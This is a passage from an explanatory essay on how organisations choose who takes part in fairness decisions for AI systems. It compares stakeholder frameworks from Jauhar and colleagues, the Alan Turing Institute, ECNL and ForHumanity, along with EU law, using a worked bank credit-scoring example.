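This second meaning suits fairness decisions much better, because applicants' own claims tend to become urgent too late to affect the threshold. What applicants know about refusals and defaults is urgent to the project while the threshold is undecided, whether or not any applicant faces a deadline. The exception could therefore cover most fairness decisions in the middle stage, leaving little of the rule. Jauhar and colleagues do not go that far, and say that development should be left to technical experts in most cases.

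### Which attribute comes first

All four attributes help to identify stakeholders, but the first paper gives three versions of the rule for when to hear them. The main discussion ranks urgency first, expertise second and power last. The conclusion ranks urgency first, then legitimacy, then power. Both rankings omit harm, which the caption to the sieve diagram lists with urgency, legitimacy and power without ranking the four.

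Jauhar and colleagues treat legitimacy as close to expertise, but a person can have a legitimate claim without expertise, so the choice of word affects the result. The table ranks four parties for the bank's choice of metric, using each later attribute to break ties. It keeps the earlier assumptions about the bank, including that nobody faces a deadline. The last column places harm first in the conclusion's version, using the narrow sense of harm that excludes shareholders' losses.

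| Party | Urgency, expertise, power | Urgency, legitimacy, power | Harm, urgency, legitimacy, power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 1st | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd |
| Shareholders | 2nd | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd |
| Refused applicants | Joint 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| People with thin credit files | Joint 3rd | 4th | 2nd |

Replacing expertise with legitimacy helps the shareholders more than the applicants. The shareholders rise to the same rank as the data scientists, while the applicants move ahead only of people whom the managers have not considered at all. Adding harm as the top criterion reverses the order. An applicant about to lose her house would come first under either of the published rankings because her claim is urgent, so leaving out harm mainly affects people who could be badly hurt but have no deadline.

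Jauhar and colleagues describe their criteria as broad reasons, not strict tests, so the table is more exact than they intended. They also say that a powerful stakeholder with urgency or expertise should be heard because of that urgency or expertise, not because of the power. But they concede that this is "very unlikely to play out", since powerful stakeholders have more control over the process and will always find a way to take part. The position of harm is therefore more important, because the rule chiefly affects people who depend on an invitation, while those with power will be present regardless of the rule.

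Data scientists have to be involved however stakeholders are ranked, because nobody else can calculate the fairness metrics. Giving priority to those harmed, such as refused applicants, would not mean having them build the model. It is harder to decide who should choose among the metrics once the data scientists have worked out the effects of each.

Jauhar and colleagues report advice that the choice of a fairness metric should depend on how and where an organisation will use the system, and on what it wants to achieve. Data scientists have no special authority on either. Refused loan applicants know a good deal about how and where the system is used, and whether lending should narrow the difference between two groups is a question about values. An applicant can judge whether a smaller difference justifies ten more wrongful refusals without understanding feature engineering.

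Early participation is a poor substitute here. Jauhar and colleagues expect concerns raised during design to shape the technical work indirectly, and a group could ask for a small gap then. But the bank can't tell how many more refusals and defaults a smaller gap would cause until it has a model to test. Participants in the design stage would therefore be setting the threshold without this information, and those who joined after deployment would find it already in force.

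The bank can solve this problem by using the sieve without the hourglass, so that it chooses stakeholders for each decision instead of for a whole stage. It could then leave the choice of algorithm to its data scientists and still involve applicants in choosing the metric and the threshold, although all three decisions belong to development. It would need to train the applicants only for those two decisions, which would also reduce the training burden that led Jauhar and colleagues to close the development stage to outside stakeholders.

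### Voting and sorting

After the participants give their views, someone has to turn them into a decision. Voting gives a clear answer if the options are clear, but the project's managers write the options and set the weight of each vote. Suppose four refused applicants and two lawyers from the consumer group vote for a five-point limit on the gap, and three of the bank's experts vote for a ten-point limit. The five-point limit wins six to three if all votes count equally, but the ten-point limit wins nine to six if each expert's vote counts three times.

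Jauhar and colleagues favour giving some stakeholders' views more weight in some cases, such as doctors' views over ethicists' when an AI system scans images for cancer. They note that weighting everyone equally is also a choice. When some participants have much more power than others, they suggest that developers may do better to gather everyone's input and use their own judgement, which leaves the decision with the developers.

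The alternative is sorting, in which the developers simplify the input into points they can act on. Inclusive sorting keeps all the input and groups it, for instance by urgency, while selective sorting discards some of it. Jauhar and colleagues present sorting as a form of consensus building in which a solution emerges from deliberation among all the parties. But the sorting may happen after the participants have left, in which case they have no part in that deliberation.

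*Opening the black box of participatory planning* (2021), the Swedish study that is the source of the two terms, found that this was the usual pattern. Its researchers interviewed 12 officials from six municipal planning authorities and observed three meetings at which officials discussed what residents had told them. A single planner often did a rough first screening of the suggestions. Officials then asked whether each remaining suggestion was possible, legal and proper, and all three questions left room for judgement. Few of the authorities had a fixed procedure. At one meeting, some attendees showed their opinion of a suggestion with snorts or muffled laughter.

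Inclusive sorting involves judgement as well. A comment about streetlights can go under traffic or safety, and separating summer visitors from permanent residents can hide a difference between men and women. The officials also treated some comments, such as a request to fix a street lamp, as maintenance and passed them to other departments. A bank could easily do the same if an applicant says that the model leaves out the rent she pays in cash. If the bank filed this as a customer service complaint, the people choosing the data would never see it.

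The Swedish study is small and covers modest local plans in which business interests were weak. A bank has money at stake in how it reads its applicants' comments, so it has more reason to discard inconvenient ones. Jauhar and colleagues warn developers not to change the substance of comments when simplifying them, and give the example of Black mortgage applicants who explain in detail why a system is refusing them unfairly. One way to check that the substance is intact would be to send the simplified version back to the applicants before the bank acts on it.

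### Facial recognition and language models

In their second paper, Jauhar and colleagues apply the sieve to facial recognition in Indian policing and to large language models in healthcare, where such models might write patient summaries, suggest diagnoses or run advice chatbots. They identify these stakeholders:

| Case | Party | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Police and lawmakers | Power, legitimacy |
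| Policing | Civil society | Legitimacy, harm |
| Policing | Facial recognition companies | Power |
| Policing | People awaiting trial | Legitimacy, urgency, harm |
| Policing | Judges | Power, legitimacy |
| Healthcare | Doctors | Power, legitimacy |
| Healthcare | Patients | Urgency, harm |
| Healthcare | Funders | Power |
| Healthcare | Legal team | Power, legitimacy |
| Healthcare | Developers | Legitimacy |
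| Healthcare | Hospital administration | Power, harm |

People awaiting trial have more attributes than anyone else in either case. Their claim is legitimate because police use the system's results against them, urgent because they are on trial, and supported by the harm a wrong judgment could do them. Patients can also be harmed by a wrong result, but the paper does not treat their claim as legitimate and does not explain the difference. The first paper's rule that an important stakeholder needs two attributes no longer applies, since companies and developers have one each and both take part in the sample decisions.

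Three of those decisions concern policing. Lawmakers, civil society and representatives of affected populations would discuss whether police should use facial recognition at all. Civil society, the police and the company would then choose the training data. People awaiting trial are not named in this second decision, despite their three attributes. The third decision, about what counts as a match, would develop over several rounds, with no list of participants.

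The people a dataset is meant to represent have a lot to lose from how it is collected and labeled. Jauhar and colleagues explain that a system trained on too few faces from one group may perform badly on that group. UTKFace, a public dataset from 2017, put all Indian faces under a single label, so a developer who relied on those labels could not measure whether the system made more mistakes with people from one region of India than another. Developers who choose which groups to label are also choosing whom to protect, and members of a group are the people most likely to notice that it is missing.

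Defining a match is also a fairness decision. The Delhi police treat a similarity of 80% as a positive match. Lowering that threshold would produce more false matches, and raising it would miss more real ones. Jauhar and colleagues call the figure arbitrary, and suggest that judges and police might have more weight than others in deciding whether matches are valid as evidence. People whom the system has wrongly identified would have reason to object, since they are the ones harmed by a false match.

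The healthcare example is a language model that writes discharge summaries. Patients, doctors and developers would decide together whether the idea is feasible, but doctors would mainly judge the medical side and developers the technical side. The patients' part in this judgment is not specified in the paper. They might, for instance, say whether they could understand the summary at home, or which errors would worry them most.

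No police force or hospital took part in either case. Jauhar and colleagues set out to test the first paper's conclusions, but they call their result conceptual and leave trials in real settings to future research. Yet elsewhere they say that participation has now mitigated the problems of facial recognition. A press release from IIT Madras (2024) made a broader claim, quoting a Vidhi researcher as saying that the findings "demonstrate how participatory processes can enhance AI solutions". The papers show that someone can fill in the sieve for two kinds of system, but they contain no evidence that doing so changed a decision or reduced an error.

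### What developers still decide

Some people whom Jauhar and colleagues consulted on a draft objected to assigning stakeholders to stages at all. They argued that everyone concerned may need a say at every stage, since developers cannot know what a person has to contribute before hearing it. Jauhar and colleagues accept that the assignment will be imperfect, but reply that it is guidance, which developers may depart from when the circumstances justify it.

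This answers the objection but weakens the method, because developers can choose whether to consult refused applicants about the metric or keep to the hourglass. Jauhar and colleagues also let developers decide whether to ask for input before or after choosing a course of action. A bank could therefore set its threshold, invite comments afterwards and still have followed the sieve.

They acknowledge that much depends on the developers' judgement. They concede that their own classifications are subjective, and note that project managers, or government departments in the public sector, have the authority to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Their only proposal for limiting that discretion is legislation that defines the legitimate stakeholders in an AI system's design, development and deployment. Such a law could require a lender to hear from refused applicants before it sets an approval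 threshold, but its drafters would first have to decide which applicants qualify.

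## Choosing participants by how much a system affects them

Other frameworks start with how a system affects people, whether or not its managers have noticed them. The most detailed comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, was preparing rules on AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure to help developers comply with those rules.

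### Power as a reason for protection

Leslie and colleagues keep the word "salience" but use it for a different purpose. In their method, a project team lists its stakeholders and then works out which groups the system is most likely to affect, which most need its benefits, whose rights are at stake, and whose influence is limited. The aim is to find the most affected, most vulnerable and least influential people and take special care to involve them.

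This approach gives higher priority to parties who lack power, unlike the 1997 model, because powerful parties can usually make themselves heard without an invitation. The table compares the two approaches at the bank, again assuming that nobody faces a deadline. The last column is one reasonable reading of the Turing questions, which include no formula for combining the answers.

| Party | Class in the 1997 model | What the credit model could cost them | Influence over the bank | Priority under the Turing questions |
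|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Dominant | Some profit | High | Low |
| Consumer group | Dominant | Little directly | Moderate | Low |
| Refused applicants | Discretionary | A loan they would have repaid | Low | High |
| People with thin credit files | Nonstakeholder | An offer they never hear about | None | Medium |

A lack of influence is not enough by itself to justify choosing someone as a participant. When a bank refuses an applicant, neither she nor her brother has influence over the bank, but he usually has much less to lose.

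Leslie and colleagues also separate rights-holders from duty-bearers. Everyone holds human rights, but the assessment concentrates on people whose rights the project may damage. The duty-bearers are the organisation running the project, its suppliers and the state, which have obligations to the rights-holders. This distinction handles the owner of the for-profit prison better than Miller's harm attribute does. A more accurate court tool might reduce his income but would not violate his rights, whereas a defendant imprisoned because of a wrong score loses his liberty.

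Rights are harder to apply to lending. An applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination but no general right to a loan. If a bank refuses two creditworthy people, one because of her race and the other through a random error, the first has the clearer claim under a rights framework, even though both may suffer the same loss, such as missing out on a house.

The Turing team's later workbook for British civil servants, *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), defines salience as the degree to which an affected stakeholder has legitimate interests, rights or vulnerabilities at stake, can influence the project, or has claims that need urgent attention. This partly restores the older meaning of salience, based on legitimacy, power and urgency, so influence again counts in a stakeholder's favour.

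The workbook's exercise on setting priorities, however, uses the 2021 criteria. In it, a fictional council wants a model to classify every local site as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Tom, who owns property, hopes to sell some of it and would gain from the development. Ali, a child, could lose his garden. Nick is a homeless transgender man, and the new homes could be in areas where he is unsafe. Participants decide whom to put first, but the discussion questions favour Ali and Nick, who have more to lose than Tom. If Tom had friends on the council, he would gain salience under the definition but have an even weaker case for priority in the exercise. The exercise is the better guide for a fairness decision, because having friends on the council would not give Tom a stronger interest in the model.

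### Matching involvement to the stakes

Once a team has set its priorities, it chooses how much say to offer stakeholders. Leslie and colleagues describe four levels in both documents. The last column applies them to the bank.

| Level | What participants can do | Typical method | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn what the team has decided | Newsletter, public meeting | The bank announces its threshold |
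| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Survey, short interview | Applicants answer questions about refusals |
| Partner | Help choose the topics and share in decisions | Focus group | Applicants and data scientists agree on a threshold |
| Empower | Make decisions, with the team's support | Citizens' jury | A jury that includes applicants sets the threshold |

The choice depends partly on risk. In the 2021 proposal, the team scores each possible harm by adding a likelihood between 1 and 4 to a severity of up to 6. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The highest score determines the recommendation for the whole project. If that score is in the high range, Leslie and colleagues recommend comprehensive engagement, such as partnering with rights-holders or empowering them.

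Adding the severity and likelihood scores makes the method cautious. A harm of the greatest severity and the lowest likelihood scores 7, which is high, so a court tool that very rarely sends an innocent person to prison would still call for a lot of stakeholder involvement. Multiplying the two scores would give the same harm 6 out of a possible 24. Leslie and colleagues also want the team to check with experts and stakeholders that a severe harm judged unlikely is in fact unlikely.

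The other consideration is the team's own background, which Leslie and colleagues call positionality. If nobody on the bank's team has ever struggled to get credit, the team has more to learn from people who have. A team can still choose less involvement when money or time is short, but it should record why. It also has to deliver the level of involvement it promises, so it cannot promise to empower people and then only send them a newsletter.

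The workbook allows less active engagement for low-stakes systems, meaning those that are not safety-critical, do not directly affect people's lives and do not use sensitive data. A credit model would not qualify because it directly affects people's lives and probably uses sensitive data. The workbook treats a system that plans bus routes and timetables as medium to high risk. For this system, a local authority holds focus groups with residents and recruits a citizens' jury, which gathers evidence and drafts a roadmap for the system's design.

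### Finding the people affected

A team can set priorities only among the people it has identified. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, has a separate step for deciding whom to engage. ECNL developed the guidance with more than 300 people and groups. It is concerned that organisations usually work down a list of shareholders, funders, users and customers, and so miss people who never use the system. It is exploring the reverse order, starting with the people most affected and working outwards.

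Teams begin with six tests, adapted from the Consultation Institute. The right-hand column gives possible answers for the bank.

| Test | Possible answers at the bank |
|---|---|
| Whom does the system affect directly? | Refused applicants, borrowers who cannot repay |
| Whom does it affect indirectly? | Their families, shopkeepers whose customers can no longer borrow |
| Whom could it affect in certain circumstances? | People with thin credit files, if the bank uses it for prescreening |
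| Whose help does it need? | Data scientists, data suppliers, the regulator |
| Who has expertise? | Researchers on lending, the consumer group |
| Who has relevant experience? | People whom earlier models refused, debt advisers |

The first test's prompt about who cannot easily avoid being affected is especially useful for fairness decisions. An applicant can go to another bank if one will accept her, but people with thin credit files cannot opt out of a prescreening they have never heard of. The tests also consider power, since the fourth includes anyone who could obstruct the project. The bank would list its regulator there because it needs the regulator's cooperation, not because the regulator bears the harm.

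The team then places everyone on a map with impact on one axis and influence on the other. ECNL and SocietyInside rate migrants who undergo risk assessment at borders, and poor neighbourhoods under heavy policing, as high impact and low influence. Some of their other examples are less convincing. They rate groups that know little about AI, such as elderly communities, as low impact and low influence, but a pensioner who has never heard of credit-scoring models can still lose a loan because of one. They rate large technology companies as high impact because the companies shape AI systems, not because the systems affect them. A bank that used both meanings of impact could rank its shareholders beside the applicants it refused.

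When a team cannot reach affected people directly, ECNL and SocietyInside suggest proxies, such as representative organisations, researchers, relatives and carers. They also suggest involving the general public in some cases, for example when a technology affects a large share of citizens or challenges a fundamental right. In a pilot with the messaging platform Discord, whose safety team was building models to detect abusive content, Discord's staff found that identifying stakeholders took significant work. ECNL could draw on its own network, an option most companies lack.

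A third guide, *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, is a 2025 draft from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. It divides stakeholders into direct and indirect. Direct stakeholders include employees, customers, users, communities and regulators. Indirect stakeholders include society, non-profit organisations and the environment. This division differs from the one in value-sensitive design, which depends on whether a person interacts with the technology or its output.

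ForHumanity also places stakeholders in five rings around the company that makes an AI system: the development team, the rest of the organisation, customers and regulators, directly affected consumers, and society. Influence over the design generally decreases from one ring to the next, but harm does not necessarily decrease. Suppose the bank buys its credit model from a software company. The bank is in the third ring as a customer, and its applicants are in the fourth as the bank's clients. People with thin files, who are not the bank's clients, are in the fifth with the rest of the public.

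The draft also revises the power-interest grid, a standard chart in project management. Project managers usually just keep people with low power and high interest informed. ForHumanity changes the instruction to "Actively Engage", arguing that companies focused on shareholders have neglected this group. But it calls only for monitoring people with low power and low interest, such as the general public. If interest means concern about the project, people who don't know that a system scores them will look uninterested. To avoid overlooking them, the bank would have to judge interest by what people stand to lose.

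### What the law requires

The Council of Europe has since adopted a Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires the countries that join it to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights. Their measures must consider stakeholders' perspectives, especially those of people whose rights a system may affect, but only "where appropriate". In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing these risks. One of its four parts is a stakeholder engagement process, as in the Turing proposal. HUDERIA is not binding, so a country can join the treaty and assess risks in another way.

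The EU's AI Act has more precise duties, but they concern assessment more than consultation. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which categories of people it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and how they will respond if something goes wrong.

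The article does not require them to consult any of the people they describe. The Act's preamble says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required all but small and medium-sized organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible.

Even a duty to describe people has some value. A bank that used its model for prescreening in the EU would have to consider whom the prescreening affects, which could bring people with thin files to its attention for the first time. People can object only to systems they know about, so it also helps that the Act requires organisations to tell them when using certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

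These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix* dates to July 7, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

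Organisations will have to complete the assessment on an official form and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a European Commission notice from November 16, 2026, invites comments on a draft of the form until January 15, 2027. If the form required organisations to state whom they had consulted, a bank that had consulted nobody would have to tell the authority, even without a duty to consult.

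EU-funded researchers give separate advice in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which includes a section on participation but is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores. It does not average the results across rights, so a low risk to applicants' privacy cannot cancel out a high risk of discrimination.

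EU data protection law comes closer to requiring consultation. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, which would normally include automated credit scoring. It must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". As in the treaty, this qualifier leaves a lot of discretion to the body with the duty.

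### Dependence and domination

Measuring how much a system affects people does not explain why they should have a say in it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a reason in *Ethical risk for AI*. They distinguish the roles of deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. One person can have all three roles, such as a passenger in a self-driving taxi, who chooses the ride, benefits from it and could be hurt in a crash. A cyclist beside the taxi could also be hurt, but did not choose the ride and does not benefit from it.

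Their argument, applied to the bank, runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank decides how large a gap in approval rates to accept, and applicants bear the risk of a wrongful refusal.
2. Applicants cannot make that decision themselves, so they depend on the bank to make it properly.
3. If nothing constrains the bank's choice, applicants are subject to its will. Republican political theory calls this domination, and objects to it even when the powerful party happens to choose well.
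4. The bank therefore has responsibilities towards applicants that should keep their dependence from becoming domination.

This explains what can be wrong with a fairness decision that harms nobody. Suppose the bank's data scientists happen to choose the threshold applicants would have chosen. The applicants have lost nothing this year, but they have no protection if the bank changes the threshold next year. Douglas and colleagues similarly regard reckless driving as a possible wrong even if the driver hits nobody.

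Dependence comes in degrees. A defendant cannot choose another court, while a loan applicant in a large city may have a dozen other lenders. But if all of them use the same scoring model, she has much less choice than she seems to, and she depends mostly on the company that supplies the model.

The argument still depends on a view about who owes what to whom. The prison owner's income may depend on a court tool that he does not control, but the court has no duty to keep his cells full. Douglas and colleagues can exclude him because they define ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder fails to meet an ethical responsibility to another. An organisation has to know its responsibilities to apply that definition, so it faces much the same moral question as when it judges legitimacy.

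The fourth step does not lead directly to participation either. Douglas and colleagues emphasise accountability. For example, a surgeon who uses an AI-designed tool must be able to explain that decision to the patient. A legal rule or a right of appeal to an independent body could also limit the bank's power. An advisory panel of applicants may limit it less than either if the bank can ignore or dissolve the panel. The argument from domination therefore supports rights that applicants can enforce more strongly than invitations that the bank can withdraw.

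### Objections to choosing by impact

An organisation has to choose participants before it knows whom the system will harm. In both Turing documents, the team works alone at first, using documents and desk research to identify stakeholders, rank them and choose how to involve them. It checks its conclusions with stakeholders only afterwards. If the bank's team forgets people with thin files at the start, the people it invites may not think of them either.

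The frameworks partly address this. Leslie and colleagues want teams to repeat the analysis throughout a project, and ECNL and SocietyInside recommend continuing engagement after launch because some effects are unexpected. ForHumanity treats every list an organisation draws up internally as incomplete, so that people can identify themselves as stakeholders later, although only those who know about the system can do so.

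The bank can also recruit people whom earlier systems affected. It cannot yet say which applicants the new model will wrongly refuse, but instead of guessing, it can use its records to find people whom its old model refused and who then repaid a loan from another lender, as well as borrowers who defaulted. This would not work for a system without a predecessor, and it could miss new harms.

Impact is harder to use for choosing participants when a system is general-purpose. Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and for a widely used language model that may mean nearly everyone. One person might use the model to write a letter, and a bank might use it in refusing someone else a loan. The bank can still choose participants by impact, because it knows what it uses the model for and who its applicants are. Impact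 is much less useful to the developer, whose choice of training data affects all these uses at once.

The developer could draw a citizens' jury at random from the public, but a small jury easily misses small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random jury of 24 has a 79% chance of including no one from it. ForHumanity wants a group's share of participants to at least match its share of stakeholders, which would require a jury of 100 to guarantee this group one seat. It accepts that some groups may need more than their proportional share. The developer would then have to decide which groups those are, which again requires judging who is most affected.

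Impact also does not settle how much say each person should have or whose view should prevail, although it does identify whom the bank should consult. When the bank equalises approval rates, it badly affects both the creditworthy people it refuses in A and the borrowers who default in B, but a change that spares one group may not help the other. Going back to unequal rates would spare both, but it would reopen the gap that the bank set out to close.

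People can also have a lot at stake in a decision they are poorly equipped to make. A patient has more to lose from a badly shaped surgical tool than the surgeon does, but hardly anyone would ask the patient to design it. The patient can protect herself by refusing to let the surgeon use it on her. The bank's applicants cannot do the same, because the bank sets one threshold for all of them and no individual applicant can refuse it.

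## Choosing participants by what they know, and the three approaches compared

An organisation can also choose participants for what they know. The bank's data scientists would lose little from an unfair credit model, but the bank cannot measure unfairness without them. A refused applicant knows how the refusal affected her, even if she probably can't calculate a fairness metric.

### Three kinds of knowledge

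Technical skill is the ability to build and test models. Domain knowledge is a professional or scholarly understanding of the field where a system is used, such as lending, medicine or law. Lived experience is what people learn by being subject to a system or situation. One person can have more than one of these, like a debt adviser who once defaulted on a loan.

| Kind | Who has it at the bank | What they may know | What they may not know |
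|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Data scientists | How many more defaults a smaller gap would cause | Why a reliable borrower has had six addresses |
| Domain knowledge | Risk director, regulator, consumer group | How lenders usually treat seasonal income | What a family gives up after a refusal |
| Lived experience | Refused applicants, people with thin credit files | What a refusal cost them, or how they pay rent without leaving a record | How often the model refuses people like them |

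According to *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025), researchers in health and design already treat lived experience as expertise, but AI research has largely overlooked it. The paper focuses on users, meaning the people who consume a technology and those who operate it for them. Many of the people a system assesses belong to neither group. Park (2022), in *Making AI Inclusive*, calls them "impacted non-users" and gives the example of British students whose A-level grades the exam regulator determined with an algorithm in 2020. The bank's refused applicants are also impacted non-users.

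People with lived experience of the same problem rarely all describe it the same way. *Cripping AI* (2026) examines three cases of disabled people's experience with language, information and speech, and argues that developers should preserve differences between people's accounts instead of assuming one correct version. A bank that invites only one refused applicant would miss how other applicants' experiences of refusal differ.

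### Matching people to questions

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, advises companies to decide what they need to know before they decide whom to ask. Its working draft *Use Case Expert Feedback and Guidance* (2024) warns that the scope of a problem can widen or narrow the range of people who seem to be experts on it. Its example is a team building a chatbot to help home-care aides in emergencies. If the team defines the problem as giving correct medical advice, it will probably invite emergency doctors. If it defines the problem as helping an aide who is alone with a client, the aides become experts too. Similarly, the bank will turn to its data scientists if it asks how to predict default, and to applicants if it asks why reliable payers get low scores.

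Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) has separate entries on selecting participants, their expertise and their authority. For selection, a company should establish its criteria for including and excluding people, who sets those criteria, and how much of this participants can see. For expertise, it should decide which kind of insight it needs. The options include background on a topic or group, one person's experience of a product, and patterns of behaviour that hold for a larger group. A refused applicant can describe her own experience, but the bank needs a researcher or its own records to identify a wider pattern.

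The same guidance profiles possible participants by what they know and how much they can influence the company. Groups of employees with a shared identity, such as employees with disabilities, have easy access to decision-makers. But they may differ from the wider community in income or education, and may hold back criticism to protect their jobs. Residents of an underserved neighbourhood know its problems first-hand but can influence the company only as individuals. In these profiles, influence depends more on closeness to the company than on relevant knowledge. A bank that consulted only the people easiest to reach could therefore ask its own staff about being refused credit and miss the residents who have experienced it.

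Partnership on AI also warns that when a company opens its process to outsiders, people who already have ties to the company are the most likely to take part. It advises companies not to assume that a self-described expert, or any single member, can speak for a whole community. For teams with more experience of public engagement, it recommends publishing the selection criteria, letting people object to exclusions, and recruiting both critics and affected people who will never use the product.

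In one of its guidelines on AI, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says designers should involve people who know things the designers need, even if those people will never use the system and so have no requirements for it, as well as people who do have requirements. An academic who studies lending could therefore advise the bank without having any stake in its model. The guideline does not specify whether she should have as much say as an applicant, which matters little while she is explaining evidence but a great deal if the group votes on the gap.

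Madaio and colleagues (2020), in *AI Fairness Checklist*, leave the same question open. They tell teams to seek input from stakeholder groups, domain experts and employees at each of the four stages before launch. One of these stages is defining the fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them, which would usually fall to technical experts in the hourglass pattern. The checklist has no rule for weighing the three sources, so if applicants want deviation limited to five points and a lending expert prefers ten, a team that follows every item must still choose between them.

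### Fairness as an agreement

Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose that stakeholders should agree on what fairness means for each system. They argue that the mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another and that no single interpretation suits every system.

Their process has nine steps, numbered from 0:

- **Step 0:** The development team studies the setting and the likely effects, identifies stakeholders, and agrees fairness objectives with them. The stakeholders can conclude that nobody should build the system.
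- **Steps 1 to 3:** The team documents users' needs, looks for its own biases and invites stakeholders into design sessions.
- **Steps 4 to 6:** It prepares the data, programs the model and tests it for unfairness, using feedback from users.
- **Steps 7 and 8:** It launches the system with public measures of its effects, then consults stakeholders again and revisits the objectives.

Curto and Comim count everyone the system affects, inside or outside the company, as a legitimate stakeholder. The development team balances technical expertise against diversity of perspective among the stakeholders' representatives. Using impact to determine who is eligible and expertise to influence the mix is sensible, though the same team both identifies the stakeholders and strikes the balance.

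They also limit what the group can agree to. To guard against a discriminatory result, they require at least demographic parity and negative dominance, under which, for example, Black applicants should not make up most of the people a recruiter rejects. Suppose group B is the disadvantaged group at the bank. With a perfect model, the bank refuses 40 people in A and 70 in B, so B accounts for 64% of refusals. If it refuses 50 in A and 60 in B, B still accounts for 55%. Of the five options considered earlier, only the three with equal approval rates pass both tests, and each causes 30 errors. Participants who preferred a ten-point gap with 20 errors could not choose it. The safeguard protects weaker participants from a bad bargain, but it also removes much of what they were supposed to negotiate.

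Curto and Comim acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the process on a real project. They expect tension between stakeholders and suggest that teams seek expert advice on helping participants speak freely. But they don't say what to do if the group cannot agree, in which case the bank would probably make the decision itself.

### Whether expertise confers legitimacy

Jauhar and colleagues count doctors and data scientists as legitimate stakeholders in their cancer example because of their expertise. Presumably they reason that experts are more likely to be right, so other people should accept their decisions. The first claim is often true, but the second follows only if the decision is within their expertise.

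Suppose a statistician has published the best research on loan defaults but has never dealt with the bank. Under the definition of legitimacy that Ajmani and colleagues tested, she is not a legitimate stakeholder, because nobody at the bank has a moral or contractual obligation to her beyond what they owe everyone. Her knowledge is a good reason to ask for her advice, but it doesn't entitle her to a vote. Their alien legislator, by contrast, is legitimate because it was elected, and would be even if it knew nothing about statistics. The bank's data scientists qualify through their employment contracts, as its cleaners do.

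A defender could reply that people often want experts to decide for them. Most patients consider a doctor's influence justified, which makes it legitimate by Jauhar and colleagues' test. Deferring to experts works well when everyone shares an aim, such as finding a tumour, and outsiders can check the expert's record. It works less well in lending, where a shareholder and an applicant can accept the same forecast of defaults and still want different decisions.

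### Facts and values in a single cut-off

Whether a score predicts default is a factual question, so the bank can compare its scores with later repayments and eventually find out if a data scientist is wrong. Repayment records can't settle whether it is worse to reject someone who would have repaid or to lend to someone who defaults, because that is a question of value.

The bank's cut-off depends on both. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) gives the calculation for a different problem, whether to keep offering a donated kidney in the standard order or depart from it. The same calculation works for loans. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would repay. Count the cost of a default as 1 and the cost of wrongly refusing a creditworthy person as β. The expected cost of approving the applicant is then 1 − *p*, and the expected cost of refusing her is β*p*. Approval costs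 no more than refusal when 1 − *p* ≤ β*p*, which means when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

Data scientists can estimate *p*, but their training does not cover what β should be. The table uses invented costs and an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying.

| View of the two errors | β | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank loses $10,000 on a default and $1,000 on a wrongful refusal | 0.1 | 91% | Refuse |
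| A default is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal | 0.33 | 75% | Approve |
| The two are equally bad | 1 | 50% | Approve |
| A wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a default | 2 | 33% | Approve |

All four views use the same forecast of the applicant's chances. The bank would refuse her only if it counted nothing but its own money, so a more accurate forecast would not settle the disagreement unless it moved her across one of the cut-offs.

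*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that in 1975 medical researchers derived the best threshold for cases where the probabilities and patient preferences are known, but that people choosing thresholds have generally not used their result. In machine learning, the usual threshold is 50%, which the paper describes as a convention without a clear principle. By the formula above, 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad, so a data scientist who leaves it unchanged has made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

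Other fairness decisions also combine the two kinds of question:

| Decision | Factual question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect | Do foreign workers with good payment records get lower scores? | Should the bank correct the difference? |
| Which metric to use | Who would gain or lose a loan under each metric? | Who should bear the errors? |
| How large a gap to accept | How many more errors would a smaller gap cause? | Is a smaller gap worth those errors? |
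| What remedy to offer | How many wrongful refusals would a human review find? | Do they justify the staff time? |

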